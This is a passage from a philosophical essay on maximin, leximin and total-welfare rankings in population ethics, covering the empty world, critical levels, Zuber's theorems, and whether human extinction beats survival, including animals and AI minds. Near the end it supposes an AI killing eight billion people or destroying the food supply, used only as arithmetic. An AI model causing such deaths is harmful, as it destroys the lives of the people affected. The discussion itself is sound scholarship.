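Suppose the evidence puts the chance of M between 5 and 30 per cent. The expected total of the gamble is then between 263 billion and 710.5 billion. The safe option's total is 10 billion, so it drops out at step 1. If the chance of M could be as high as 60 per cent, the expected total of the gamble could be as low as −274 billion. Both options then reach step 2, and the safe one wins. If nothing is known about the chance of M, step 2 is the same as ordinary maximin. If the chance is known exactly, the whole procedure is the same as maximising expected value.

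Its weakness, for a cautious person, is that step 1 can discard the safest option. Suppose one option is worth 10 in one state and 0 in another, a second is worth 0 and 10, and a third is worth 4 in both. At least one of the first two has an expected value of 5 or more, whatever the probabilities. Step 1 therefore eliminates the third option, although it has the best worst case. Stewart notes that Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, first avoiding catastrophe and then maximising expected value.

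### Four worlds in two orders

The two rules differ in how they treat probabilities, and they also rank worlds differently when the outcomes are certain. If each option is sure to lead to one populated world, worst-state maximin ranks the options by those worlds' totals.

| World | Lowest lifetime welfare | Rank by worst-off person | Total welfare | Rank by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | +80 | 1 | 10 billion × 80 = 800 billion | 1 |
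| D | +1 | 2 | 10 billion × 1 = 10 billion | 3 |
| M | −99 | 3 | 10 billion × (−99) = −990 billion | 4 |
| F | −100 | 4 | 9,999,999,999 × 80 − 100 = 799,999,999,820 | 2 |

Both rankings put G first and D above M. They differ only on F, where one person lives at −100 and everyone else at +80. F ranks last by its worst-off person but second by its total, which is almost as high as G's.

The two rules disagree because worst-off-person maximin ignores how many people are at the lowest level. Suppose more and more people in F fall from +80 to −100. The lowest level stays the same, so worst-off-person maximin ranks a world with one person at −100 and a world with ten billion people at −100 equally. Leximin favours the world with fewer people at −100 but, like worst-off-person maximin, ranks all these worlds below M.

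Each extra person at −100 lowers the total by 180, which is small compared with the 800 billion total when everyone is at +80. F stays above D until about 4.39 billion people are at −100. With 4.3 billion people at −100 and 5.7 billion at +80, the total is 26 billion, compared with 10 billion in D, where everyone has a life slightly worth living. Five lives at +80 offset four at −100 in the total, even though the people who live well do nothing for those who suffer.

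Ranking by the worst-off person is flawed because it ignores how many people suffer, and ranking by the total is flawed because it lets enough good lives outweigh any number of terrible ones. Someone who thinks F is better than M but worse than D can't accept either ranking.

### Combining people and combining states

We can treat an option as a table of numbers with a row for each person and a column for each state. To reduce the table to a single score, we need a way to combine the numbers across people within an outcome and a way to combine them across states.

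Let uᵢ(a, s) be the lifetime welfare of person i if the chooser takes option a and the state is s, and let p(s) be the probability of that state. Using either a minimum or a total for people, and either a minimum or an expectation for states, gives four scores:

- the lowest individual welfare in any state, minₛ minᵢ uᵢ(a, s);
- the lowest total in any state, minₛ Σᵢ uᵢ(a, s), which is the score in worst-state maximin;
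- the expected lowest welfare, Σₛ p(s) minᵢ uᵢ(a, s), which extends worst-off-person maximin to gambles;
- the expected total, Σₛ p(s) Σᵢ uᵢ(a, s), which uses no minimum at all.

The table below applies the two rules to three options. One is the gamble, with a 90 per cent chance of G and a 10 per cent chance of M. Another leads to D for certain, and the third leads to F for certain.

| Score | Gamble on G or M | D for certain | F for certain | Best option |
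|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest welfare in any state | −99 | +1 | −100 | D |
| Lowest total in any state | −990 billion | 10 billion | 800 billion − 180 | F |
| Expected lowest welfare | +62.1 | +1 | −100 | Gamble |
| Expected total | 621 billion | 10 billion | 800 billion − 180 | F |

Comparing the options in pairs separates the two decisions. D and F involve no uncertainty, so their ranking depends only on how a score combines different people's welfare. D ranks higher on both scores that use the lowest individual welfare, and F ranks higher on both that use totals. The gamble and D involve no inequality within any state, so their ranking depends only on how a score combines states. D ranks higher on both scores that use the worst state, and the gamble ranks higher on both that use expectations.

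### When the order matters

The four scores all combine people first and states second. When both steps take a minimum, the order makes no difference. Finding the worst-off person in each state and then the worst state gives the lowest number in the table, and so does finding each person's worst state and then the worst-off person.

The order matters when we combine a minimum with an expectation, as the earlier example of partial insurance showed. In a simpler case, a fair coin decides which of two people gets 10 and which gets 0. If we combine people first, the lower figure is 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the expected minimum is 0. If we combine states first, each person expects 5, so the minimum expectation is 5.

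The expected minimum can never be higher than the lowest expected welfare. In every state, the lowest welfare is no higher than any person's welfare, so its average across states is no higher than any person's average. The two are equal if the same person is worst off in every state.

Economists call the minimum expectation an *ex ante* evaluation and the expected minimum an *ex post* one. The terms refer to judging before or after the uncertainty is resolved (Mongin and Pivato, 2018). *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) discusses three policies that show what each evaluation misses, using examples from Ben-Porath and colleagues' *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*. The policies, with 10 as the prize, are as follows.

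| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected minimum | Minimum expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin decides who gets 10 | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 0 | 5 |
| The same person gets 10 either way | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The coin decides whether both get 10 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 | 5 |

The expected minimum scores a fair coin flip the same as giving the prize to a favourite, although only the coin flip gives both people a chance. The minimum expectation scores the coin flip the same as a policy under which the two people always end up equal. Averaging the two scores separates all three policies, with 2.5 for the coin flip, 0 for choosing a favourite and 5 for the equal outcome.

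Gajdos and Maurin prove that any ranking that meets five conditions must lie strictly between the ex ante and the ex post evaluation whenever these differ. The proof doesn't cover a pure minimum over people, because one of the conditions requires that improving a single person's prospects makes a policy better if nothing else gets worse. A minimum doesn't change unless the improvement reaches the worst-off person. The three coin cases still apply to a pure minimum, though.

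Adding people's outcomes avoids the problem. In the original coin flip, the expected total and the total of the two expectations are both 10, because addition gives the same answer in either order. *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) reports proofs that requiring the two orders to agree leaves only utilitarian addition.

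## Where a world with nobody in it belongs in the ranking

Addition also gives the empty world, E, a definite place. Its total is 0, so the five worlds rank, from best to worst, G, F, D, E, M. E ranks below every world with a positive total, even F, and above every world with a negative one.

The minimum welfare in E is undefined because E has no worst-off person. The average is also undefined, since it would be 0 divided by 0. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, notes that someone who ranks worlds by average welfare must either stipulate a value for empty worlds or set them aside.

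Someone who ranks worlds by their worst-off person faces the same choice. They can leave E out of the ranking or treat it as if its lowest welfare were plus infinity, zero or some positive number.

| Treatment of E | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| No place in the ranking | G, D, M, F |
| Plus infinity | E, G, D, M, F |
| The neutral level, 0 | G, D, E, M, F |
| A positive level, here +5 | G, E, D, M, F |

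The order in the last row depends on the level chosen. A level between 0 and +1 gives the same order as zero, and a level above +80 gives the same order as plus infinity.

E outranks M and F in all of the last three rows because each row gives E a value of zero or more, while any world that contains extreme suffering has a minimum below zero. E therefore outranks every such world, however many people in it live well. Even without extreme suffering, a single life slightly below neutral is enough to rank a world below E. None of this applies if E has no place in the ranking.

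Giving E a negative value would leave the same problem for worlds with even lower values. With E at −99.5, M would outrank E but F still would not. To rank below every populated world, E would need a value lower than that of any possible life, and then creating a single person in lifelong agony would improve on E.

### Leaving the empty world out

Economists who study maximin for populations of different sizes have mostly left E out. Zuber ranks only populations of at least one person, and so does Sakamoto (2024) in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*. Bossert (1990), in *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size*, starts from a given society and asks how to treat adding one more person. For many purposes the omission is harmless. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size*, note that their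 results hold with or without a "null alternative" in which nobody is alive.

Whether the ranking includes E, the empty world, does matter when having nobody is one of the options. The same three economists describe such a choice in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (1997). A planner has a fixed amount of one resource and decides how many people will share it equally. Suppose a person needs one unit for a neutral life and the planner has only half a unit. Even a single person with all of it would have a life not worth living, but a ranking without E still has some population at the top. Blackorby and colleagues think it implausible to rule out a population of zero at every level of resources. When resources are very scarce, it seems natural to allow that having nobody alive might be best.

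They also prove that including zero requires very little. As long as the planner wastes nothing, the choices fit some consistent ranking if and only if they meet one condition: if having nobody is among the best choices at some level of resources, it is the only best choice at every lower level. The condition is necessary because if some population were as good as E at the lower level, each of those people could have more at the higher level. The result would be better than E, so E could not be among the best choices there.

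All three numerical treatments of E meet this condition. If the planner compares minimums and ignores population size, the best population is a single person, who gets everything. The planner should then create that person if their welfare would exceed the value given to E, and otherwise nobody. If E's value is plus infinity, the planner should never create anyone.

### The argument for plus infinity

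Adding people to a population never raises its minimum welfare, since each newcomer either leaves the minimum unchanged or lowers it. If we extend this rule to E, the empty world, then E's minimum must be at least as high as that of any populated world, because every population can be formed by adding people to E. A world with one person at +81 has a minimum of +81, so E's minimum must be at least +81, which already ranks E above G. The same argument works for one person at +1,000 or +1 million. If welfare has no upper limit, no finite number is high enough, so E's minimum must be plus infinity. E then ranks above every populated world, however good.

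Mathematicians use this convention because it keeps their formulas consistent when they divide a set into parts and one part is empty, but it is a poor guide to how good E is. Adding people never lowers a maximum, so by the same reasoning the highest welfare in E must be minus infinity. E would then be the best possible world when ranked by its worst-off person and the worst possible when ranked by its best-off person, although it contains neither. It is true that everyone in E lives above +80, but only because E has nobody who could be an exception, and it is true for the same reason that everyone in E is in agony.

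Placing E at the top therefore needs an ethical argument. The philosopher Christoph Fehige offers one, which Arrhenius examines at length. On Fehige's view, *antifrustrationism*, a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied preference is only as good as having no preference. Someone who wants a muffin and gets one is no better off than if they had never wanted it. E contains no preferences, so none are frustrated, and Fehige concludes that "nothing can be better than an empty world". This is slightly weaker than setting E at plus infinity, because a world where everyone gets everything they want would tie with E. But nearly every very good life includes some disappointment, and a single frustrated preference anywhere in G would put G below E.

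Fehige argues in his defence that the only alternative is an obligation to have children. Arrhenius replies that this confuses what is better with what is obligatory. Someone can think that a world of very satisfied people is better than E and still deny that anyone has to create it. Even people who judge actions by their consequences can give weight to other things, such as parents' freedom to decide for themselves. Likewise, ranking E above F leaves open whether anyone should bring E about.

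The reply defeats Fehige's defence, but it doesn't show that satisfied lives make a world better than an empty one. The stronger objection is to the view of welfare behind the claim, that no life can be better than neutral. This view implies that a single year with every preference satisfied is as good for someone as a hundred such years, and better than a hundred years with all but one preference satisfied. Hardly anyone would accept this about their own life.

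Arrhenius also considers a milder interpretation, on which some lives are good for the people who live them but only a perfect life is good enough to make up for being created. That amounts to setting E at the highest possible positive level. Either way, Fehige's theory cannot rank the outcomes in many easy cases. One such case compares a large population in torment with a population one person larger, in which everyone is blissful but has some frustrated preference. The extra person counts as worse off than if they had never existed, and the theory provides no way to weigh that small loss against the torment of all the others.

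### Comparing a life with no life

The case for putting E at zero usually begins with the idea that someone who never exists gets nothing good and nothing bad, which sounds like a welfare of zero. Thomas calls people who accept comparisons between existing and never existing *comparativists*. *Non-comparativists* think these comparisons are a category mistake, like asking whether the number two is redder than the sun. In their view, a person who never exists has no welfare level, not even zero, so existing cannot be better or worse for anyone than never existing.

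Two of Thomas's examples support opposite conclusions. In the first, a woman in very early pregnancy can take a vitamin that would give her child a very happy life instead of a mediocre one, but would lower the child's chance of existing from 95.01 to 95 per cent. Thomas finds it obvious that she should take it if she is choosing for the child's sake. Comparativists can easily explain this. If a very happy life is worth 10, a mediocre one 1 and non-existence 0, the vitamin raises the child's expected welfare from 0.9501 to 9.5.

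In the second example, someone has a frozen embryo that would grow into a happy person. They can incubate it, or they can toss a coin to decide whether to. By the comparativist's figures, incubating it is worth 10 to the child and tossing the coin is worth only 5. But Thomas and many others have the intuition that the two options are equally good for the child, who, if born, will be just as happy either way.

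Non-comparativists may conclude that E, the empty world, should have no place in the ranking, but this has a serious drawback. They cannot say that anyone in M would have been better off never existing. If that settles how M compares with E, then M is not worse than E.

Thomas describes two ways for non-comparativists to avoid this result. They can say that a terrible life is bad for the person who lives it, without being worse for them than something else, and that this is reason enough to prevent it for their sake. Or they can take the impersonal view, which Thomas finds in the philosopher John Broome's work, that a world can be better or worse for containing a certain life even if existing is neither better nor worse for the person. Either response lets non-comparativists rank E against populated worlds, so they can think that non-existence has no welfare level and still put E at zero.

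Zero is the natural choice if a life makes the world better or worse only by being good or bad for the person who lives it. A life at the neutral level is neither good nor bad for that person, so a world that contains only that life is exactly as good as E.

A positive level is harder to defend. At +5, E outranks D, in which ten billion people all have lives worth living. Thomas writes that it "smacks of inconsistency" for comparativists to call a life worth living worse than never existing. The position is consistent on the impersonal view, but still strange, because a life could be good for the person who lives it yet make the world worse.

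People accept a positive level mainly because of a problem with totals. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population has a higher total even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He called the claim that the larger population would be better the *repugnant conclusion*. Blackorby and colleagues avoid it by setting a *critical level* above neutral and subtracting it from each person's welfare before adding up the total. With a critical level of 5, everyone in D contributes −4, so D scores −40 billion. E still scores 0, and the order by adjusted totals becomes G, F, E, D, M.

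Arrhenius shows that this solution has a very unpleasant consequence. For any population with lives not worth living, some population with lives worth living ranks lower. For example, 300 million people at −100 score −31.5 billion, which is better than D's −40 billion.

Ranking by the lowest welfare doesn't have that consequence, since −100 is always worse than +1. But a positive critical level is also less necessary under this rule, because if only the minimum counts, no number of people at +1 can outrank G, whatever value E has.

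### A chance of never existing

Rawls's veil of ignorance doesn't settle where E belongs, because the people behind it are certain that they exist, so E isn't a possible outcome for them. As Thomas reports, the philosopher Gregory Kavka objected in 1975 that this favours people who exist over people who might or might not. To compare two worlds, Kavka proposed imagining an equal chance of being anyone who exists in either. Because it is odd to doubt one's own existence, he also suggested imagining a guardian who chooses for a client who may never exist.

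To get maximin from this set-up, we have to assume that a prospect is only as good as its worst possible outcome, a principle Thomas calls *Pessimism*. Thomas points out that Pessimism leads to very different versions of maximin depending on how we treat non-existence.

Suppose first that non-existence counts as zero and that G, D, M and F contain the same ten billion people. A guardian chooses G over E because the client is certain to get +80 in G and 0 in E. The guardian chooses E over F because the client might be the person at −100 in F. The full order is G, D, E, M, F, the same as when we put E at zero directly.

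But this version gives strange results when populations differ in size. Suppose another world contains everyone in G plus one more person, and they all live at +0.01. The client might be the extra person, who doesn't exist in G, so the worst outcome in G is now 0. The guardian must choose the larger world, although ten billion people would have far better lives in G. If the client might also be someone who exists in none of the worlds, then G, D and E all have a worst outcome of 0 and tie for first.

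The guardian could instead consider only the cases in which the client exists, an approach that Thomas calls *conditionalism*. G is then worth 80 however many people it contains, and the guardian compares any two populated worlds by their minimums. This approach leaves E out of the ranking, because the client never exists in E.

A strict non-comparativist would go further and refuse to compare any prospect in which the client is certain to exist with one in which the client might not exist. This also leaves E out of the ranking, but it makes populations of different sizes incomparable, even when one is blissful and the other is in torment.

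None of this gives much support to any particular place for E, because Pessimism is hard to accept. The chances behind this veil are known and equal, and Thomas considers Pessimism a completely implausible way to evaluate known chances. In the vitamin example, for instance, if non-existence counts as zero, Pessimism makes taking the vitamin and not taking it equally good for the child, because the worst outcome is 0 either way.

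### Maximin for populations of different sizes

The guardian who considers only cases in which the client exists arrives at Bossert's rule, which compares minimums directly and ignores population size. Bossert derived it from an axiom about adding one person and several standard conditions for populations of a fixed size. Zuber objects that the rule ranks any population below a single person who is better off than its worst-off member. One person at +81 therefore ranks above the ten billion people at +80 in G.

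Under this rule, one could remove people from G one at a time until a single person was left without making the world worse at any step. The rule doesn't cover removing the last person, which is an improvement if E is at plus infinity and a loss of 80 if E is at zero.

*Critical-level leximin*, which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proposed in 1996, takes population size into account. Under this rule, adding one person at a fixed critical level to any population leaves the world exactly as good as before. To compare two populations of different sizes, one can therefore add people at the critical level to the smaller one until the numbers match, then use leximin.

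This procedure also works for E. With a critical level of 5, E is as good as ten billion people at +5, which puts it below G and above D, M and F. With a critical level of zero, E falls between D and M.

The drawback is an extreme preference for larger populations. To compare G with a population of ten billion and one people at +5.01, we add one person at +5 to G. The worst-off person in G is now at +5, so the other population ranks higher. One additional person has outweighed a loss of almost 75 for each of the others. If the critical level is zero, the larger population could rank higher even with everyone in it at +0.01. This is much worse than Parfit's original problem, in which the larger population had to be enormous, so a supporter of critical-level leximin has a strong reason to choose a positive level.

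Zuber looked for a rule between these two. After deriving maximin for populations of equal size, he added two principles for populations that differ in size. The first is that every population has a welfare level, zero or higher, at which adding one person makes the world neither better nor worse, though this level can vary between populations. The second, *ratio-scale invariance*, is that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number never changes the ranking of two worlds.

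Zuber's Theorem 2 states that a maximin ranking satisfies both principles if and only if it gives each world a score of the following kind. Let n be the number of people and m the lowest welfare. Then

score = m if m ≤ 0, and score = κₙ × m if m > 0.

The weight κₙ is 1 for a single person and never falls as the population grows.

For positive minimums, the weights come from the principle about multiplication. Suppose one person at 10 is exactly as good as two people at 6. If we double the welfare levels, one person at 20 must be as good as two people at 12, and the same holds for any other positive multiple. Going from one person to two therefore always makes up for the same proportional fall in welfare, so κ₂ is 10/6.

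The principle about adding people implies that population size makes no difference when the minimum is negative. Suppose everyone is at −5. There must be some level, zero or higher, at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. That person is better off than everyone else, so the minimum is still −5. Since maximin ranks outcomes only by their minimum, n people at −5 must be exactly as good as n + 1 people at −5.

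Zuber's rules allow for many attitudes to population size. If every weight is 1, the result is Bossert's rule. If the weight is n, the number of people, then the score of a world where everyone has the same positive welfare is its total welfare. Other weights fall in between, growing with population but never passing a limit. For example, if the first person adds 1 to the weight, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on, the weight never exceeds 10.

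According to his Proposition 2, these rules avoid the repugnant conclusion if and only if the weights have a limit. With a weight of n, 801 billion people at +1 outrank G. With a limit of 10, no number of people at +1 can score more than 10, while G scores about 800. But a single person at +801 then outranks G, so the limit reduces Bossert's problem but doesn't remove it.

The rules also narrowly avoid what Arrhenius named the *sadistic conclusion*, that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than people with lives worth living. Adding a million people at −50 to M is exactly as good as adding a million at +50, because the minimum stays at −99 in both cases. For the same reason, doubling the population of M makes it no worse. Zuber accepts that this is a defect, and he constructed a version based on leximin in which adding someone with a life below neutral always makes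 a world worse.

Adding someone with a good life can also make a world worse. If one person at +1 joins G, its score drops from about 800 to about 10 when the weights have a limit of 10. Zuber mentions a proof by the philosopher Erik Carlson that offers some defence of this result. Carlson shows that something close to the repugnant conclusion follows if adding good lives never makes a world worse and if a more equal population with a higher average is better than a less equal one of the same size.

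The case of someone at exactly zero is harder to defend. Sakamoto proved that no ranking can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion while meeting four further conditions. One condition is that adding a person at zero to a happy population is acceptable if everyone else's life improves enough. Zuber's rules with limited weights avoid both conclusions by violating this condition. If one person at zero joins G, the score is 0, even if everyone else rises to +8,000. With E at zero, the empty world would be exactly as good as that world.

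Zuber doesn't include E, but if we extend his two principles to it, its value must be zero. By the first principle, E must be exactly as good as some single life at zero or above. This rules out plus infinity, which no life can equal. Suppose that life were at +5. Doubling everyone's welfare changes nothing in E, so by the second principle E would also be as good as one person at +10. It can't be as good as both, because one person at +10 is better than one at +5. Only a life at zero stays the same when doubled. Someone who wants to leave E out can refuse to extend the principles to it, and someone who prefers a positive level can reject the second principle.

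The table shows the scores of all five worlds with E at zero, under three choices of weight.

| World | Every weight is 1 | Weight equals n | Weights with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 80 | 800 billion | about 800 |
| D | 1 | 10 billion | about 10 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | −99 | −99 | −99 |
| F | −100 | −100 | −100 |

The weights multiply only positive minimums, so they change how far G and D are above E but don't affect M or F. Therefore, no choice of weights can put F above E.

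## Why human extinction is not an empty world

E is a world in which nobody ever lives. Human extinction could not bring it about, because every outcome includes the people who have already lived. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite an estimate of about 100 billion such people. If humanity died out tomorrow, the outcome would still include them all, so it would still have a worst-off person.

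According to Asheim and Zuber, counting everyone who ever lives is the standard approach in population ethics. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) likewise compares extinction and survival as two complete histories that share the actual past and differ in whether humans die out by a certain date. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer claimed that it would have been better if the earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. He was making a different comparison, in which one of the worlds is much closer to E.

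### The tie between extinction and survival

Suppose the worst life so far has a lifetime welfare of −100. Suppose also, for now, that dying out doesn't change anyone's lifetime welfare, perhaps because people just stop having children. We can then treat the four populated worlds as possible futures that follow the same past.

| What comes next | Lowest later life | Lowest life in the whole outcome |
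|---|---|---|
| Nobody (extinction) | none | −100 |
| G, everyone at +80 | +80 | −100 |
| D, everyone at +1 | +1 | −100 |
| M, everyone at −99 | −99 | −100 |
| F, one person at −100 and the rest at +80 | −100 | −100 |
| F with its worst life at −101 | −101 | −101 |

Under worst-off-person maximin, the first five outcomes tie. If p is the lowest welfare in the past and f is the lowest in the future, extinction scores p and survival scores the lower of p and f. So survival can never rank above extinction in this example, and it ranks below extinction only if some future life is worse than every past one. The value of E makes no difference because neither outcome is empty. Zuber's weights also make no difference, because every minimum here is negative.

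So the rule is indifferent between extinction and F, whereas it would favour extinction if extinction led to E. But indifference is hardly more attractive. The rule also gives no reason to prefer ten billion very good lives to extinction, or to ten billion lives at −99.

The tie is also easily broken. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the worst future life will be at −150, and that otherwise no future life will fall below −100. The expected lowest welfare is then −100.5 if humanity survives and −100 if it dies out. Extinction therefore ranks higher, as it would with any chance above zero.

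The chance that someone in the future will have a worse life than anyone so far may not be small. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that if the population stays at its present size until the earth becomes uninhabitable, about 100 quadrillion more people will live, or a million for each person who has lived so far. If future people were as likely as past people to have terrible lives, the chance that the worst life is already over would be only about one in a million. Medicine and better government could make terrible lives rarer, but such lives would have to become very much rarer to offset the number of future people. Extinction and survival are more likely to tie if there is a limit to how bad a life can be and somebody has already reached it.

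### Counting only the lives that a choice can affect

It seems absurd that one dreadful life centuries ago could make it irrelevant whether everyone in the future lives at +80 or −99. Leaving past people out and ranking only what comes next would avoid this. But extinction would then count as E, and if E is zero, one terrible life among ten billion is again enough to make extinction rank above survival.

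Whether a supporter of maximin may do this depends on *existence independence*, the condition that the existence of people with the same welfare in two outcomes doesn't affect how those outcomes are ranked. Asheim and Zuber report that Broome, and Blackorby and colleagues, consider this condition reasonable, and that it lets us look only at the people a choice affects. Ranking by total welfare satisfies it, because leaving out the unaffected people subtracts the same amount from both totals.

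Maximin violates existence independence. One person at 10 is better than one person at 5, but if we add someone at 0 to both, the outcomes tie. Leaving out the person at 0 therefore changes the ranking. Asheim and Zuber argue that a ranking without existence independence must take account of unaffected people, and that it must count the dead among them to stay consistent over time. They make this point about rank-discounting, though elsewhere in the same paper they favour counting only present and future people.

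Tarsney and Thomas give an example of such inconsistency, in which two people choose one after the other. Each wants the highest average welfare among those who live from the time of their own choice onwards.

1. The first chooser creates either one person at 0, who will die before the second choice, or one person at −1, who will live after it.
2. The second chooser creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

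If the first chooser creates the person at 0, the second will ignore that person and create the one at 6, which gives an average of 3 by the first chooser's count. If the first chooser creates the person at −1, the second will add the three people at 5, because they dilute the bad life more than the one person at 6 would. The average is then 3.5, so the first chooser prefers to create the person at −1. But creating the person at 0 and the three at 5 would have been better than this by both counts, with an average of 3.75 by the first chooser's and 5 by the second's.

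Maximin is less vulnerable to this problem. Once the early lives are over, raising the lowest later life can't reduce the lowest life overall, so a later chooser who ignores the dead does nothing that an earlier one would oppose. The exception is when one option is extinction. Suppose that everyone so far has lived at +10, and the later chooser can either create people at +1 or let humanity end. Extinction is better if the chooser counts everyone, because the minimum stays at +10, but creating the people is better if the chooser counts only later lives and E is zero.

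If E is at plus infinity, such conflicts never arise, but then extinction is better than any future. They also don't arise if the worst past life is at −100 and E is at zero, because a future that is better than extinction when we count only later lives then ties with it when we count everyone. Inconsistency over time is therefore a weak objection to leaving out a past as bad as ours.

A better objection is that leaving the past out is hard to justify. Tarsney and Thomas argue that we have reason to make the world better, and that it is much harder to explain why we should improve only the part we can still influence. Rawls, however, thought the past should be treated differently because later generations can do nothing for the least fortunate earlier one, and questions of justice don't arise about facts that nobody can change.

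But this doesn't support ranking futures by their worst-off later person. Rawls concluded that the difference principle doesn't apply between generations. If it did, it would require people to save nothing for later generations, or too little to build a society in which everyone can exercise the basic liberties. He used a separate principle to decide how much each generation should save.

### Leximin and the shared past

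Someone could instead count everyone and use leximin to break the tie. When two outcomes have the same number of people, removing anyone whose welfare is the same in both doesn't change the ranking, so past people cancel out. But extinction and survival contain different numbers of people, so comparing them by leximin requires a convention for the missing ones.

Take a past of two people, at −100 and 20, and a future of three, at −1, 80 and 80. Critical-level leximin, with the level at zero, fills the gaps as follows:

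- extinction: (−100, 0, 0, 0, 20);
- survival: (−100, −1, 20, 80, 80).

The worst-off people in the two outcomes are equally well off, but the second worst-off person is worse off if humanity survives, so extinction is better. The two past people don't affect this result because, as Tarsney and Thomas note, critical-level leximin is *separable*, so we can ignore any group that both outcomes share. This leaves a comparison between three people at 0 and the three future people.

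This restores the preference for extinction in a strong form. With a critical level of zero, extinction is better than any future with even one life below neutral, and higher critical levels favour extinction even more. Maximin is indifferent between extinction and a future of ten billion very good lives, while leximin with a critical level of zero favours extinction over such a future if one person in it has a life slightly below neutral.

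### Going extinct and being extinct

So far we have assumed that dying out harms nobody. In reality it might involve billions of early deaths, so it helps to distinguish *going extinct*, the process in which the last people die, from *being extinct*, the state that follows. As Mogensen points out, billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. If extinction is bad in a way that those deaths are not, the reason seems to be that nobody comes afterwards.

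Under worst-off-person maximin, the absence of people after extinction can't count against an outcome, because it adds no one worse off than those who have already lived. The way people die out can lower the minimum, but it often won't. Suppose the worst-off person who ever lived had a lifetime welfare of −100, and AI kills eight billion people instantly and painlessly, leaving each with a lifetime welfare of +30 instead of +60. The minimum stays at −100, so this outcome ties with one in which people choose to have no children and live out their lives. Neither rule accounts for whether killing is wrong for reasons other than the welfare it destroys.

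How AI causes extinction can still matter. If it destroys the food supply and the last survivors endure years of hunger and violence, some of their lives may fall below −100. Extinction would then rank below any future in which nobody's life is that bad. Even a painless death can have this effect if it prevents a recovery. Someone whose life so far stands at −110 might have recovered and finished at +10. If AI kills that person now, the minimum is −110, whereas it would be −100 if humanity survived and no other life were worse than that. Worst-off-person maximin would then favour survival.

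Ranking by total welfare counts both the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct. The eight billion early deaths lower the total by 240 billion. If the alternative was G, being extinct lowers the total by a further 800 billion. If the alternative was M, being extinct avoids a total of −990 billion, so extinction is better by 750 billion despite the deaths.

### Animals that outlive humanity

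Human extinction would leave many animals alive. An engineered pandemic, for example, would be unlikely to wipe out species distantly related to humans, because pathogens spread less easily to them. Mogensen notes that a well-known argument that extinction would minimise suffering leaves out animals. Leaving them out also affects any ranking of futures by their worst-off individual, which might be an animal.

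Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 500 quintillion vertebrates have lived in the past 500 million years. Most wild animals die young, and they think it plausible that the animals' average welfare is slightly below zero. But the worst life may be far below the average. If some animal has already had a life at −200, a future human life at −150 would no longer break the tie between extinction and survival.

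Animals could also make survival better or worse than extinction. Suppose some wild animals will have lives at −250 unless people learn to prevent this. Survival has the higher minimum if people succeed and cause nothing worse, but extinction does if they instead keep animals in conditions worse than any in nature. Nobody knows enough about the worst animal lives to say which is more likely.

Some philosophers think animals should count for less than people. Tarsney and Thomas discuss the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that a mouse might count for a fiftieth as much as a human. That would greatly reduce the effect of mice on a total, but it wouldn't affect a minimum, which depends only on how bad the worst life is. A limited capacity for welfare could keep a mouse from being the worst-off individual, if it means the mouse's life can't be nearly as bad as a human life. One could also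 leave animals out entirely. Mogensen finds it very hard to believe that inequalities involving animals matter morally, but reports that some philosophers think they do.

Past animals can even affect worst-state maximin. Nobody knows how much they suffered, so the past total may differ between states. If it were the same in every state, it would change all the totals equally and cancel out. The example below, in billions, shows how a difference in past totals can change a choice.

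| | State 1 | State 2 | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | −1,000 | 0 | |
| Option A, later lives only | 10 | −500 | −500 |
| Option B, later lives only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option A, everyone | −990 | −500 | −990 |
| Option B, everyone | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

Option B is better if we count only later lives, but option A is better if we count everyone. The ranking can change in this way only when the facts about the past are connected with the facts that determine the future. If every possible past could occur with every possible future, the worst case for both options would include the worst past, which would again cancel out.

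### AI minds as successors

AI systems could also be among the worst-off, if they can suffer. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) argues that it is deeply uncertain whether they can, and that wrongly assuming they can't might lead to suffering on an industrial scale. McClelland proposes first asking an easier question, whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this to ruling out colour experiences in sharks, which we can do without knowing whether sharks are conscious, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart.

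An AI system that lacks such states can't suffer, even if it is conscious. If it has them, whether it is conscious is outside the chooser's control and therefore part of the state of the world. Under worst-state maximin, even a very small chance that the system is conscious and suffering can then determine the choice.

History may be a poor guide to how bad such lives could be. Mogensen reports the idea that digital minds could have forms of experience that no biological creature can have, and that people could copy these minds cheaply. He also imagines billions of emulated minds, originally made by scanning human brains, that continue to exist after the last human organism dies. People may disagree about whether humanity is extinct in that case, but neither maximin rule depends on the answer, because both count everyone with welfare.

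The next table shows some possible outcomes, again with a past whose worst life is at −100. The totals leave out the past, which is the same in every row, and any welfare lost through early deaths.

| What comes next | Lowest life in the whole outcome | Total of later lives |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives, as in G | −100 | 800 billion |
| Humanity survives, as in M | −100 | −990 billion |
| Extinction with no successors | −100 | 0 |
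| Extinction, then a trillion AI minds at +80 | −100 | 80 trillion |
| Extinction, then a trillion AI minds at −150 | −150 | −150 trillion |

The last outcome, extinction followed by suffering AI minds, is the worst by both measures. It is worse than survival even if the alternative is M. If one option is certain to lead to this outcome and a second is certain to lead to any of the other four, worst-state maximin favours the second.

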